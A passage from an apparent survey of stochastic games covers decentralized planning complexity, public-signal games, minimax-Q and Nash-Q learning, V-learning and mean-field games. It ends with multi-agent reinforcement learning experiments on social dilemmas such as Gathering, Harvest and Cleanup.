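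Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in a shorter paper with the same title, give a simpler proof for the last row. It starts from a tiling problem, which asks whether tiles can cover an n-by-n board when there are rules about which types may be neighbours and which type goes in the top left corner. Writing down n takes only about log n digits, so the board can be exponentially larger than the description of the problem. The proof turns this into a game:

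1. Chance picks two positions on the board and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its own position.
3. The agents get −1 if the answers break a rule or if they name different tiles for the same position, and 0 otherwise.

Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be sure of 0 only if both answer from one consistent tiling of the whole board. Finding a perfect joint strategy therefore solves the tiling problem. For a board with about a million squares on each side, the game lasts only about 80 stages. If both agents could see both positions, they would only have to find two tiles that fit each other.

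In the third row of the table, the agents' combined signals must reveal the state, so the positions cannot be stored in a hidden part of the state. In the longer paper, the agents have to repeat their positions at the end, and the game checks one bit from each agent without that agent knowing which bit.

Settling for an approximate answer does not help in the worst case either, according to earlier work cited in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026). Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication can improve the agents' performance but leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied. Limiting how the agents affect each other does help. If each agent's actions influence only its own part of the state and its own signals, some problems in which the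 agents have to reach a goal can be solved in polynomial time.

These results concern the best joint strategy for a team. They apply only indirectly to games in which players' payoffs may differ, because such games include teams as a special case, and finding an equilibrium is a separate problem.

With no last stage, the threshold question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in 1999 for a single agent, under several ways of adding up payoffs, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that it follows for teams. If payoffs are discounted, we can still approximate the value by ignoring everything after a late enough stage. If they are averaged over the long run, no algorithm can approximate the value in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves this for an agent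 who receives no signals.

### Public signals

Players no longer need a hierarchy of beliefs if they all receive the same signals and see each other's actions. Suppose the two crews share one public reading with the same 90% accuracy. A crew that sees "depleted" may still think the reading is wrong, but it knows that the other crew saw it too and will overuse the resource. Overusing is then the best reply, so the trigger strategy is an equilibrium again, worth about 5.26 to each crew.

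In a zero-sum game with public signals, Shapley's equation holds with the players' common belief about the state in place of the state itself, and it has exactly one solution for any fixed δ. But the theorem that discounted values converge as δ approaches 1 no longer holds. *Zero-sum repeated games* (Ziliotto, 2013) refuted two 1986 conjectures by Jean-François Mertens with a game that has only seven states and lets the players observe their payoffs.

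The row player receives 1 in one group of states and 0 in the other. The row player decides when to leave the 0-group, and the column player decides when to leave the 1-group. A player who leaves without waiting is stuck forever with the payoff of the group they tried to leave. Waiting can reduce the risk of getting stuck. Each stage of waiting produces a good or a bad public signal with equal probability. After n good signals in a row the risk is 2⁻ⁿ, but a single bad signal resets it to 1. Reducing the risk to r takes about 2/r stages on average.

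With λ = 1 − δ as before, a player loses about r + 2λ/r on each visit to the unwanted group, where r is the risk of getting stuck and 2λ/r is the weight of the time spent waiting. The loss is smallest at r = √(2λ), where it equals 2√(2λ). The row player can choose risks of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but the rules effectively limit the column player to 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on.

- If λ = 1/512, the ideal risk is 1/16 and both players can choose it. Along discount factors of this kind, the costs are equal and the value approaches 1/2.
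- If λ = 1/2048, the ideal risk is 1/32. The column player has to accept 1/16 or 1/64, and either raises the cost to 2.5√(2λ). Along these discount factors, the value approaches 2.5/(2 + 2.5) = 5/9.

The two cases keep alternating as δ approaches 1, so the value does not converge. In a variant of the game, the values of games with a fixed number of stages also fail to converge as that number grows. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) describes a game with public signals that has no limit value when stages have a fixed length, but has one when that length approaches zero.

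Some games with public signals do have a value for all long games. Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, require that the common belief eventually stops depending on its starting point. For any way of playing, there must be one belief that the players have some chance of coming close to after enough stages, whatever they believed at first. This holds, for instance, if the game can eventually move from any state to any other, together with any signal, no matter how the players act. Ziliotto's game fails the condition because it has absorbing states.

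Under the condition, an algorithm can approximate the uniform value to any accuracy by replacing the infinitely many beliefs with a finite grid. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can compute the value exactly, so these games are still harder than those with a visible state.

### One player who sees everything

In a one-sided game, one player knows the state and everything the other player observes. For example, an intruder in a computer network may know which machines are compromised while the defender sees only alerts. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) points out that both players can calculate the uninformed player's belief. The calculation requires the informed player's strategy, because the intruder's choices affect what the alerts indicate about the state.

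In the zero-sum case, we can therefore treat the discounted value as a function of a single belief. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends an algorithm that keeps lower and upper bounds on this function to games in which the available actions are restricted. The lower bound provides a strategy for the uninformed player, the upper bound provides one for the informed player, and the two strategies form an ε-equilibrium. Discounting matters here because Ziliotto also constructed a one-sided game with no limit value.

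### Planning together, acting apart

If the agents have no public signals, they may still be able to agree on a plan beforehand. Garrido-Merchán describes a method for teams by Nayyar and colleagues (2013) that uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all the agents know. The coordinator chooses a rule for each agent, such as "enter the door your signal points to", rather than an action, because good actions depend on private signals. Each agent then applies its rule to what it has seen. This turns the team's problem into a single-agent problem.

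If the agents have no information in common once play starts, the coordinator tracks an occupancy state, which is a probability distribution over the state and every agent's private history. For the two rescuers, the combination of a victim on the left and two "left" signals has probability 0.32. With the victim still on the left, each combination with one misleading signal has probability 0.08, and the combination with two misleading signals has probability 0.02. The four corresponding probabilities for a victim on the right are the same. The current occupancy state and the chosen rules determine the next occupancy state, because the distribution already includes all the randomness.

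The difficulty is now the number of rules. Each rescuer has only four, but three agents with eight possible private histories and four actions have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of rules at a single stage. The method is practical when most information is public. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) uses symmetry instead. If agents are interchangeable, one only needs to count how many follow each policy, which makes problems with many agents tractable.

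Opponents in a zero-sum game cannot share a coordinator, because neither would let it choose rules for both. In *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025) let each player plan separately. Each player knows which rules they have used and keeps the set of all occupancy states those rules could have led to, whatever rules the opponent used. The true occupancy state is the only one in both players' sets. The result is an ordinary zero-sum stochastic game with the same values and equilibria as the original, provided the original has a last stage. On standard benchmarks, a version of value iteration on this game matched or outperformed existing methods.

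*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) simplifies the problem of finding a strategy for only one player by letting the opponent see which rule that player has chosen at each stage. As in a one-shot zero-sum game, revealing the rule does not lower what the player can guarantee.

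## Learning to play from experience

A player can see everything that happens and still not know the rules. A new crew on the lake can watch the stock and count its own earnings, but it has to fish to find out how a heavy catch affects next season. Suppose that all players see the current state but know neither the payoffs nor the transition probabilities.

A single agent can solve this problem with Q-learning. For every state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted payoff from taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. When action a in state s yields a payoff r and leads to state s′, the agent updates

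Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where the learning rate α sets how much weight the new observation gets. The transition probabilities don't appear in the rule because likelier next states simply produce more updates. The estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α falls slowly enough.

### Minimax-Q

Littman's 1994 paper adapted Q-learning to zero-sum games by replacing the maximum with a minimax value. The estimates now cover joint actions, and after each stage the learner updates

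Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [r + δV(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of the one-shot game whose table contains the current estimates for s′. A linear program gives this value and the mixture to play. The method, called minimax-Q, amounts to value iteration with one observed next state in place of an average over all of them.

Take the interception game again, with δ = 0.9. Suppose the attacker has learned the immediate payoffs but nothing yet about the future, so the table has 0 where the routes match and 1 where they differ, and V = 0.5. The attacker now takes L while the defender guards R, gets 1, and play continues. With α = 0.5, the estimate for this joint action becomes

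0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.225.

The value of the table rises to 0.551, and the attacker's probability of taking L falls from 0.5 to 0.449. All three numbers have moved towards their correct values of 1.546, 0.607 and 0.393.

Littman tested the method on a soccer game played on a 4-by-5 grid, in which a clever defender can block any deterministic attack forever. He trained four strategies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. He then froze each strategy and trained a challenger to beat it.

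| Learning rule | Training opponent | Wins against a hand-built player | Wins against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | another minimax-Q learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | another Q-learner | 76.3% | 0% |

All four strategies won more than 99% of their games against a random player, so those games did not show which strategy was better. A Q-learner did best against the hand-built player, but only because it had by luck learned a defence that suited that particular opponent. Q-learning produces deterministic strategies, and neither of its two strategies ever scored against a challenger. An optimal strategy would have won half of its games against a challenger. Minimax-Q won fewer, so it had not converged after a million steps.

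### Why Nash values are harder to learn

For general-sum games, Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, replaced the minimax value with each player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the current table. The difficulty is that these payoffs can jump when the estimates barely change.

Suppose the players in the shared-resource game expect 0 from a depleted resource and 1.12 from a rich one. Joint restraint in the rich state is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.12 = 2.008 to each player, slightly more than the 2 from overusing alone, so joint restraint is an equilibrium. If they expect 1.10 from the rich resource instead, joint restraint is worth only 1.99, and the only equilibrium is joint overuse, worth 0. If we always pick the better equilibrium, a difference of 0.02 between two estimates grows to about 2 in a single update. In a zero-sum game, the same update would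 shrink the difference to at most 0.018.

The original convergence proof for Nash-Q, from 1998, relied on a lemma that the update is a contraction. In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling found a flaw in the lemma's proof, gave a counterexample and proposed stronger assumptions. Hu and Wellman's 2003 paper proves convergence when the one-shot games that arise during learning meet certain restrictions, but it is hard to check in advance whether they will. The restrictions may be stronger than necessary. In two grid games that violated them, Hu and Wellman found that learning always converged in the game with one equilibrium Q-function and sometimes failed to converge in the game with three.

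Picking the best equilibrium in every table can also destroy a good equilibrium. Suppose we start from the correct values for players who restrain only when the resource is rich, and apply value iteration with this rule:

| Update | Rich | Depleted |
|---|---|---|
| start | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 8.28 | 8.28 |
| 3 | 7.45 | 7.45 |

In the first update, jointly restoring a depleted resource is an equilibrium worth 9.2, so the rule selects it. Depleting the resource then loses the agents very little, so overuse becomes the better action in both states. After that, the values of both states shrink by 10% per update, towards 0.

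Even correct Q-values may not be enough to find the equilibrium, which is a more basic problem. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* with a game in which the players never move simultaneously. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Each can keep, which leaves the state unchanged, or send, which moves play to the other state, and δ is 0.75. The table gives the payoffs in this game and in a second game where they differ slightly, with player 1's payoff first in each pair.

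| State and action | Payoffs, first game | Payoffs, second game | Q-values, both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| State 1, send | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| State 2, keep | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| State 2, send | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

In both games the best replies form a cycle. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send, but then player 1 prefers to keep, so player 2 prefers to keep, and player 1 goes back to sending. Each game therefore has only one stationary equilibrium, which is randomised. In the first game player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12, while in the second game both send with probability 1/2.

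The Q-values are the same in both games, so no procedure that uses them alone can recover both equilibria. The player who chooses expects 4 from either action and is therefore indifferent, while the equilibrium probabilities are those that make the other player indifferent. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game of this type there is another with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium. They note that storing state values as well might avoid the problem. The state values differ in this example, where player 1 expects 16/3 from state 2 in the first game and 5 in the second.

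Value iteration doesn't converge to the equilibrium of the first game under any of the equilibrium-selection rules tested. It finds cycles instead, which are equilibria if the players rotate through the same list of stationary strategies. In randomly generated games with simultaneous moves, one version of value iteration found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of the largest of these games, none of the methods tested converged to a stationary equilibrium.

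Correlated equilibria pose the same difficulty when used as targets for stationary play. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) report good results on standard test games, but they prove convergence only for zero-sum games and games in which all players want the same thing.

### A moving target

All these methods keep estimates for joint actions, so a learner has to see what the others do. Each player could more simply run a single-agent algorithm and treat the others as part of the environment, but then the environment changes whenever the others learn.

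If the column player restrains with probability 0.8, a row player who restrains finds the resource rich at the next stage 80% of the time. If the column player's own learning lowers that probability to 0.5, the same action in the same state leads to a rich resource only half the time, and the row player's older data are no longer accurate. Even a drop to 0.7 can matter because, as we saw earlier, the best reply in the rich state is to restrain against a probability of 0.8 but to overuse against 0.7. Estimates that mix data from before and after the change can therefore lead the row player to choose the wrong action.

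Two learners who keep chasing each other in this way may never settle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) discusses two classic one-shot games in which standard learning rules cycle forever through six joint actions. In some versions of one of them, learners who never converge get much better payoffs along the cycle than they would in the equilibrium.

There is also a limit on what any rule of this kind can achieve. Garrido-Merchán discusses theorems that rule out a general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium for "uncoupled" learning, in which no player's rule uses the other players' payoffs. Positive results therefore restrict the game or settle for a weaker kind of equilibrium. (Some newer rules instead try to steer how the other player learns.)

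### Independent learning in zero-sum games

In zero-sum games, players can learn independently if they update their estimates of each state's value much more slowly than their estimates for each action. In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021), each player keeps estimates only for its own actions, averaged over the opponent's play. While the state values barely change, each state's one-shot game is almost fixed, so the players' strategies can approach its equilibrium. The slow updates then behave like value iteration, which converges because Shapley's operator is a contraction. The players converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1, but the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

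Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a finite-time bound for policy gradient methods, in which each player shifts their action probabilities in the direction that raises their expected payoff fastest. Each player sees only the state and their own actions and payoffs. One player has to learn much more slowly than the other, so that the faster player is always close to a best reply. The bound also requires that play reaches all relevant states often enough, which removes much of the difficulty of exploring.

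*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) presents a single learning rule for zero-sum games and games in which all players receive the same payoff. Each player maintains a fast estimate of local payoffs and transitions and a slow estimate of long-term values, using only the payoffs that player receives. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs, so it does not matter which one the players reach. When players share a payoff, some equilibria can be far worse than others, so reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee a good outcome.

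### Markov potential games

Independent learning also works in a broader class of games, called Markov potential games. Each of these games has a single function, the potential, and when only one player changes strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's expected payoff. If all players have the same payoff, that payoff is the potential. Some routing games, in which drivers slow one another down on shared roads, are also Markov potential games.

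It isn't enough for each state to be a potential game on its own, as Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, point out. The shared-resource game shows why. In either state, restraint always costs a player exactly 1, so minus the number of players who restrain is a potential for that state. Now consider the whole game with δ = 0.9, in which both players always overuse a depleted resource, and let them change their probabilities of restraint in the rich state one at a time:

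| Change | Who changes | Gain to that player |
|---|---|---|
| row from 0.5 to 1, column at 0 | row | −0.50 |
| column from 0 to 1, row at 1 | column | 8.00 |
| row from 1 to 0.5, column at 1 | row | −7.27 |
| column from 1 to 0, row at 0.5 | column | 1.00 |

The players are back where they started, so the changes in a potential would have to add up to 0. The gains add up to 1.23, so the game has no potential, even though each state has one when taken separately. The difference arises because current actions affect future states. Conversely, Leonardos and colleagues show that a Markov potential game can contain states in which the players' immediate interests are directly opposed.

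Every Markov potential game has a deterministic Nash equilibrium, and independent policy gradient reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. The update in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) adds a small multiple of the gradient to a player's action probabilities in each state and moves the result to the nearest valid probabilities. The gradient for an action in a given state is the action's expected future payoff multiplied by how often the players visit that state, so players learn slowly in states they rarely visit.

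Natural policy gradient corrects for this imbalance. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proved that it reaches an equilibrium in the limit if the steps are small enough. In *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that the number of updates needed to reach an error of ε eventually grows in proportion to 1/ε, where the best earlier result had 1/ε². Reducing the error tenfold then takes ten times as many updates instead of a hundred. This bound assumes exact knowledge of expected payoffs, so it excludes the play that real learners would need to estimate them.

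None of this ensures a good equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 4 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if their choices differ. A player's gradient points towards A only if the other chooses A with probability above 0.2. If both start below that, each pushes the other further towards B, and they converge to B, where each gets 1.

Noise can also favour the safe outcome over the good one. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learning tends to select the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric two-action game, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against a partner equally likely to choose either action. In the stag hunt, hunting the stag yields 2.5 on average against such a partner and hunting hares yields 3, so learners tend to end up hunting hares, although each would get 4 if both hunted the stag. Algorithms designed for teams can do better. *Decentralized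 Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* gives a decentralised one that reaches a team's best joint strategy rather than just any equilibrium.

### V-learning and the cost of more players

Sample complexity is the amount of experience a learner needs to get within an error ε of its target with high probability. Any method that estimates a quantity for every joint action has to try them all. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ joint actions in every state, which is too many to try even once each.

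Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoided this by having each agent store only a value for each state and stage, together with its own action probabilities there. Play proceeds in episodes of H stages. At stage h, in state s, every agent does the following independently:

1. Draw an action from the current probabilities, and observe the payoff r and the next state s′.
2. Move the value estimate for s towards r + V(s′) plus a bonus, which is larger for states with few visits and so encourages exploration.
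3. Pass the result to a separate "adversarial bandit" algorithm for that state and stage, which updates the action probabilities.

The weight on a new observation is (H + 1)/(H + t) at the t-th visit. With H = 10, this is 1 at the first visit and still 0.1 at the hundredth, whereas an ordinary average would give the hundredth observation a weight of 0.01. Recent observations get more weight because they use better estimates of later values.

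The bandit algorithm guarantees that an agent's average loss is almost as low as that of the best single action in hindsight, whatever sequence of losses the agent faces. The guarantee therefore holds even if the other agents change their behaviour, and no agent needs to see what the others do.

The final strategy is a random mixture of the strategies from training. The agents draw a past episode and play as they did then, and at each stage they redraw from the earlier visits to the current state. In zero-sum games, the two players can draw separately and still be close to a Nash equilibrium. With more players or general payoffs, all agents use the same random seed, so they always pick the same past visit. This correlates their choices and produces an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. To get a correlated equilibrium, the bandit algorithm must also ensure that no agent could have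 gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

The bounds below are in episodes and omit constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, m is the number of players, Aᵢ is the number of actions for player i, and A is the largest Aᵢ. Payoffs are at most 1 per stage.

| Equilibrium | Learning a model of joint actions | V-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, two-player zero-sum | H³SA₁A₂/ε² | H⁵SA/ε² |
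| Coarse correlated | H⁴S²A₁A₂⋯Aₘ/ε² | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Correlated | H⁴S²A₁A₂⋯Aₘ/ε² | H⁵SA²/ε² |

For the ten agents, the product of the action counts is 10¹⁰, while A is only 10. The comparison is much closer in a two-player zero-sum game, where V-learning's bound is lower only if the player with fewer actions has more than H² of them, which means more than 100 for an episode of ten stages. Every method needs at least about H³SA/ε² episodes in the worst case, so V-learning may use H² times as many as necessary.

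The strategies V-learning produces depend on the stage and on the shared random draws, so the algorithm is consistent with the result that computing stationary coarse correlated equilibria is PPAD-hard. A practical drawback is that each agent must store its strategies from the whole of training.

V-learning can find a poor equilibrium. In the shared-resource game discussed earlier, players overuse the resource at every stage in equilibrium when the last stage is fixed. V-learning agents efficiently learn this behavior without any coordination.

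Two other approaches also avoid sample requirements that grow with the product of the players' action counts. If the learners can query a simulator at any state and action, the number of samples Q-FTRL needs grows with the sum of these counts, which is 100 for the ten agents, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as the total catch. Its bound has the same form as V-learning's, so the extra structure has not yet reduced the guaranteed number of episodes.

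### Learning a model, with a guarantee

Learning a full model costs more, but it makes it possible to search for a good equilibrium or to detect that there is none. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, do this for two-player general-sum games. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which means within a chosen error ε with at least a chosen probability. Their learner knows the payoffs and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities. It controls both players during training, and repeats these steps:

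1. Estimate the transition probabilities for every state and joint action, with a margin of error that shrinks as observations accumulate.
2. If the margins could change a player's expected payoff by more than ε/4, find the joint strategy with the best worst-case chance of reaching a combination that needs more data. Play it, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, look for strategies that form an ε-equilibrium under *every* transition function within the margins, and choose those with the highest guaranteed total payoff.

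If the true game has an exact stationary equilibrium, the output is an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is at most ε below that of the best one. This goes further than the guarantees above, which don't restrict which equilibrium the learners reach.

If step 3 finds nothing, the true game has no exact stationary equilibrium, provided the solver never misses an existing solution. With margins this small, any exact equilibrium of the true game would also be an ε-equilibrium under every transition function within them, so the search would have found it. A successful search does not prove that an exact equilibrium exists, because a game without one may still have an approximate equilibrium that passes step 3.

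In experiments on a game called Cyclic Preferences, the learner correctly reported in all ten runs that no exact equilibrium exists. In hide-or-run, where no strategy achieves the game's value, it returned a strategy in which the runner hides with probability 0.999.

The number of sampled plays is at most of the order of R²H⁴S²A/(pε²), again without logarithmic factors. Here R is the largest payoff, H is the fixed number of stages, p is a guaranteed chance of reaching the combination that is hardest to reach, and A is the number of *joint* actions, so the bound again depends on the product of the players' action counts. For goals without a time limit, He and Parker replace H with an estimate of how long play can take to reach a target, and assume that the players can always reach one eventually.

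Even tiny games need a lot of data. With H = 3, R = 1 and ε = 0.2, the estimated probabilities for each combination of state and joint action can be off by at most 0.011 in total. In a game with four states and four joint actions, that takes more than 100,000 visits to every combination, and the learner used 5.9 million plays. Targeted exploration can save far more plays than it uses. In a game whose rewards come only after several coordinated moves, the learner needed 43 million plays with targeted exploration, compared with 730 million with random actions. Targeted exploration that planned for the best case instead of the worst needed almost the same number of plays, so most of the saving came from targeting rather than caution.

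### Many similar players

If thousands of boats share a lake and the state lists where every boat is, there are too many states to store even one value for each. Mean-field games replace the individual opponents with a population. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) presents this approach as a tractable way to find approximate Nash equilibria of large stochastic games. The approach requires identical players who care only about how many others are in each state, not which ones.

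A representative player faces a Markov decision process whose payoffs and transitions depend on how the population is distributed over states. An equilibrium consists of a strategy and a distribution such that the strategy is optimal given the distribution, and the distribution results when everyone uses the strategy. For 1,000 boats that can each be in one of 5 places, we need to track 5 proportions instead of 5¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements.

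The simplest algorithm starts with a guessed distribution, finds the best strategy against it, computes the distribution that strategy produces, and repeats with that as the new guess. This can overshoot. If two fishing grounds are equally good and we guess that 60% of the boats will be at the first, the best reply is to go to the second. When every boat does so, the second ground is crowded and the best reply is the first, so the guesses alternate forever. Fictitious play instead uses the best reply to the average of all past distributions. In this example, that average settles at an even split.

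Guo and Laurière also describe methods that treat the search for an equilibrium as an optimisation problem. The methods start from a linear program for a single agent, whose variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each time. One application is finding several equilibria of the same game, since a mean-field game can have more than one and a single run of an algorithm finds at most one.

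The mean-field approximation improves as the number of players grows. Under suitable assumptions, each of N players can gain only on the order of 1/√N by deviating from a mean-field equilibrium, according to *Chemotactic aggregation as cue-mediated adaptation toward Nash equilibrium* (2026). With a hundred times as many players, this gain is therefore about ten times smaller.

The approximation ignores the effect of one player on the population, but in some games the equilibrium depends on that effect. Two players in the shared-resource game can sustain restraint because either can deplete the resource alone. If each of 10,000 crews has a negligible effect on the stock, a crew that overuses the lake gains now and loses nothing later, so restraint is no longer an equilibrium. If a single careless crew could still ruin the lake, restraint might survive, but the mean-field model would be the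 wrong model.

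## Experiments on cooperation among trained agents and language models

In the shared-resource game, a player shows restraint by choosing one action. A real crew that wants to spare the lake has to do many things over a season, such as steering towards dense shoals and leaving thin ones alone, and no single turn of the wheel counts as cooperating. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole strategies. To test a two-player game, they choose a set of cooperating strategies and a set of defecting ones, let them play each other, and enter the average total payoffs in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table meets four conditions:

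- Two cooperators do better than two defectors.
- Two cooperators do better than a lone cooperator.
- Two cooperators do better than players who take turns exploiting each other.
- A lone defector does better than two cooperators ("greed"), or two defectors do better than a lone cooperator ("fear"), or both.

We can apply this to the shared-resource game with δ = 0.9, where defecting means always overusing the resource.

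| Meaning of "cooperate" | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always restrain | 10 | −10 | 12.8 | 0 |
| restrain only when rich | 10 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The first row has greed and fear, so it is a prisoner's dilemma. The second has only fear, so it is a stag hunt. The rules of the game are the same in both rows, so the result of the test depends on the choice of strategies as well as the game.

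### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 and grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hits earn nothing, but removing the other player leaves the shooter alone with the apples, so frequent firing counts as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection.

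The agents used Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of estimates, and each treated the other as part of its environment. After 40 million steps in Gathering, they fired more if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the victim for longer. In Wolfpack, wolves hunted together more if the group reward or the capture distance was larger. Nobody can write good strategies for such games by hand, so Leibo and colleagues used strategies that agents had learned under peaceful and harsh conditions to fill in the games' payoff tables. When Gathering was a dilemma, it was mostly a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken, in which greed, but not fear, gives players a reason to defect.

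Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, because the harder behaviour to learn is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. A payoff table can't show this difference in difficulty because it treats both strategies as equally available.

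A higher discount factor, which makes agents more patient, led them to defect more in both games, although earlier it made restraint easier to sustain. In Gathering, firing takes time now but brings extra apples later, so patient agents have more reason to fire. Patience helps cooperation mainly by giving weight to later retaliation, but these agents chose each action from their current view alone, so they couldn't remember an attack and retaliate. Each view covered only 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, so these are games with hidden information.

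I hesitate to call the peaceful agents cooperative. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival, so it gives nothing up by never firing.

### Harvest and Cleanup

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game now known as Harvest. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple stays empty for the rest of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps. Players can fire a beam that removes another player for 25 steps.

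For about 900 episodes, a group of independent Q-learners wandered at random, and the apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and stripped the patches so quickly that they collected less than half as many apples as before. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, eventually to slightly above its original level.

The recovery came mostly from agents learning to shoot each other with the beam, rather than from learned restraint. This left fewer players in the game to pick apples, so the patches survived. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learned strategies were much less sustainable. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. It took over a territory and kept the others out. Because it no longer shared the apples there, it faced no dilemma and harvested sustainably.

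*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used a five-player version of Harvest and added Cleanup, a game in which agents cooperate by doing work that earns them no apples, rather than by holding back as in Harvest. Apples grow in a field only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste keeps entering the river, and each episode starts with so much of it that no apples grow until an agent cleans. An agent can't collect apples while it is cleaning, so each earns more if the others do the work.

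A two-by-two table can't show the payoffs of five players, so Hughes and colleagues plot one player's payoff from cooperating and from defecting for each number of other players who cooperate. They produced defectors in Cleanup by removing some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from harvesting in areas where apples were sparse. By this test, both games are social dilemmas.

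In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt these games to run at least 50 times faster and redrew the plots using strategies that agents had learned under shared and individual rewards. In their versions of Harvest, agents have reason to defect out of fear. An agent does better to cooperate if all the others do, but in the open version a single defector can ruin the harvest by taking the last apple in patch after patch. In Cleanup, the reason to defect is greed, because once enough others are cleaning (at least three in this version), an agent gets more reward by staying in the field.

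### Changing the rewards

Agents that learned only from their own apples did badly in both games, so Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents were trying to maximise. Each agent still received its reward r, but lost something whenever its recent earnings e differed from another agent's:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

Here N is the number of agents, the sums run over the others, and e is a running total in which older rewards fade. The α term penalises falling behind and the β term penalises being ahead. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values and five agents, an agent that is 4 behind one other agent loses 5, while an agent that is 4 ahead of all the others loses only 0.2.

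The two terms helped in different games. In Cleanup, when all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned and the group did well. Dislike of falling behind didn't help there. In Harvest, that dislike helped a lot, even if only one agent had it, because that agent fined those who took too much. Each fine took 1 from the sender and 50 from the target, and the group lost a large part of its harvest to these fines.

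Both effects disappeared when the penalties arrived late. This suggests the penalties worked by giving agents an immediate signal of a distant harm, which is much easier to learn from than an empty patch several hundred steps later.

A simpler change is to let agents share rewards. Guo and colleagues varied how much each agent values another agent's reward relative to its own, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (a common reward). The table shows average returns.

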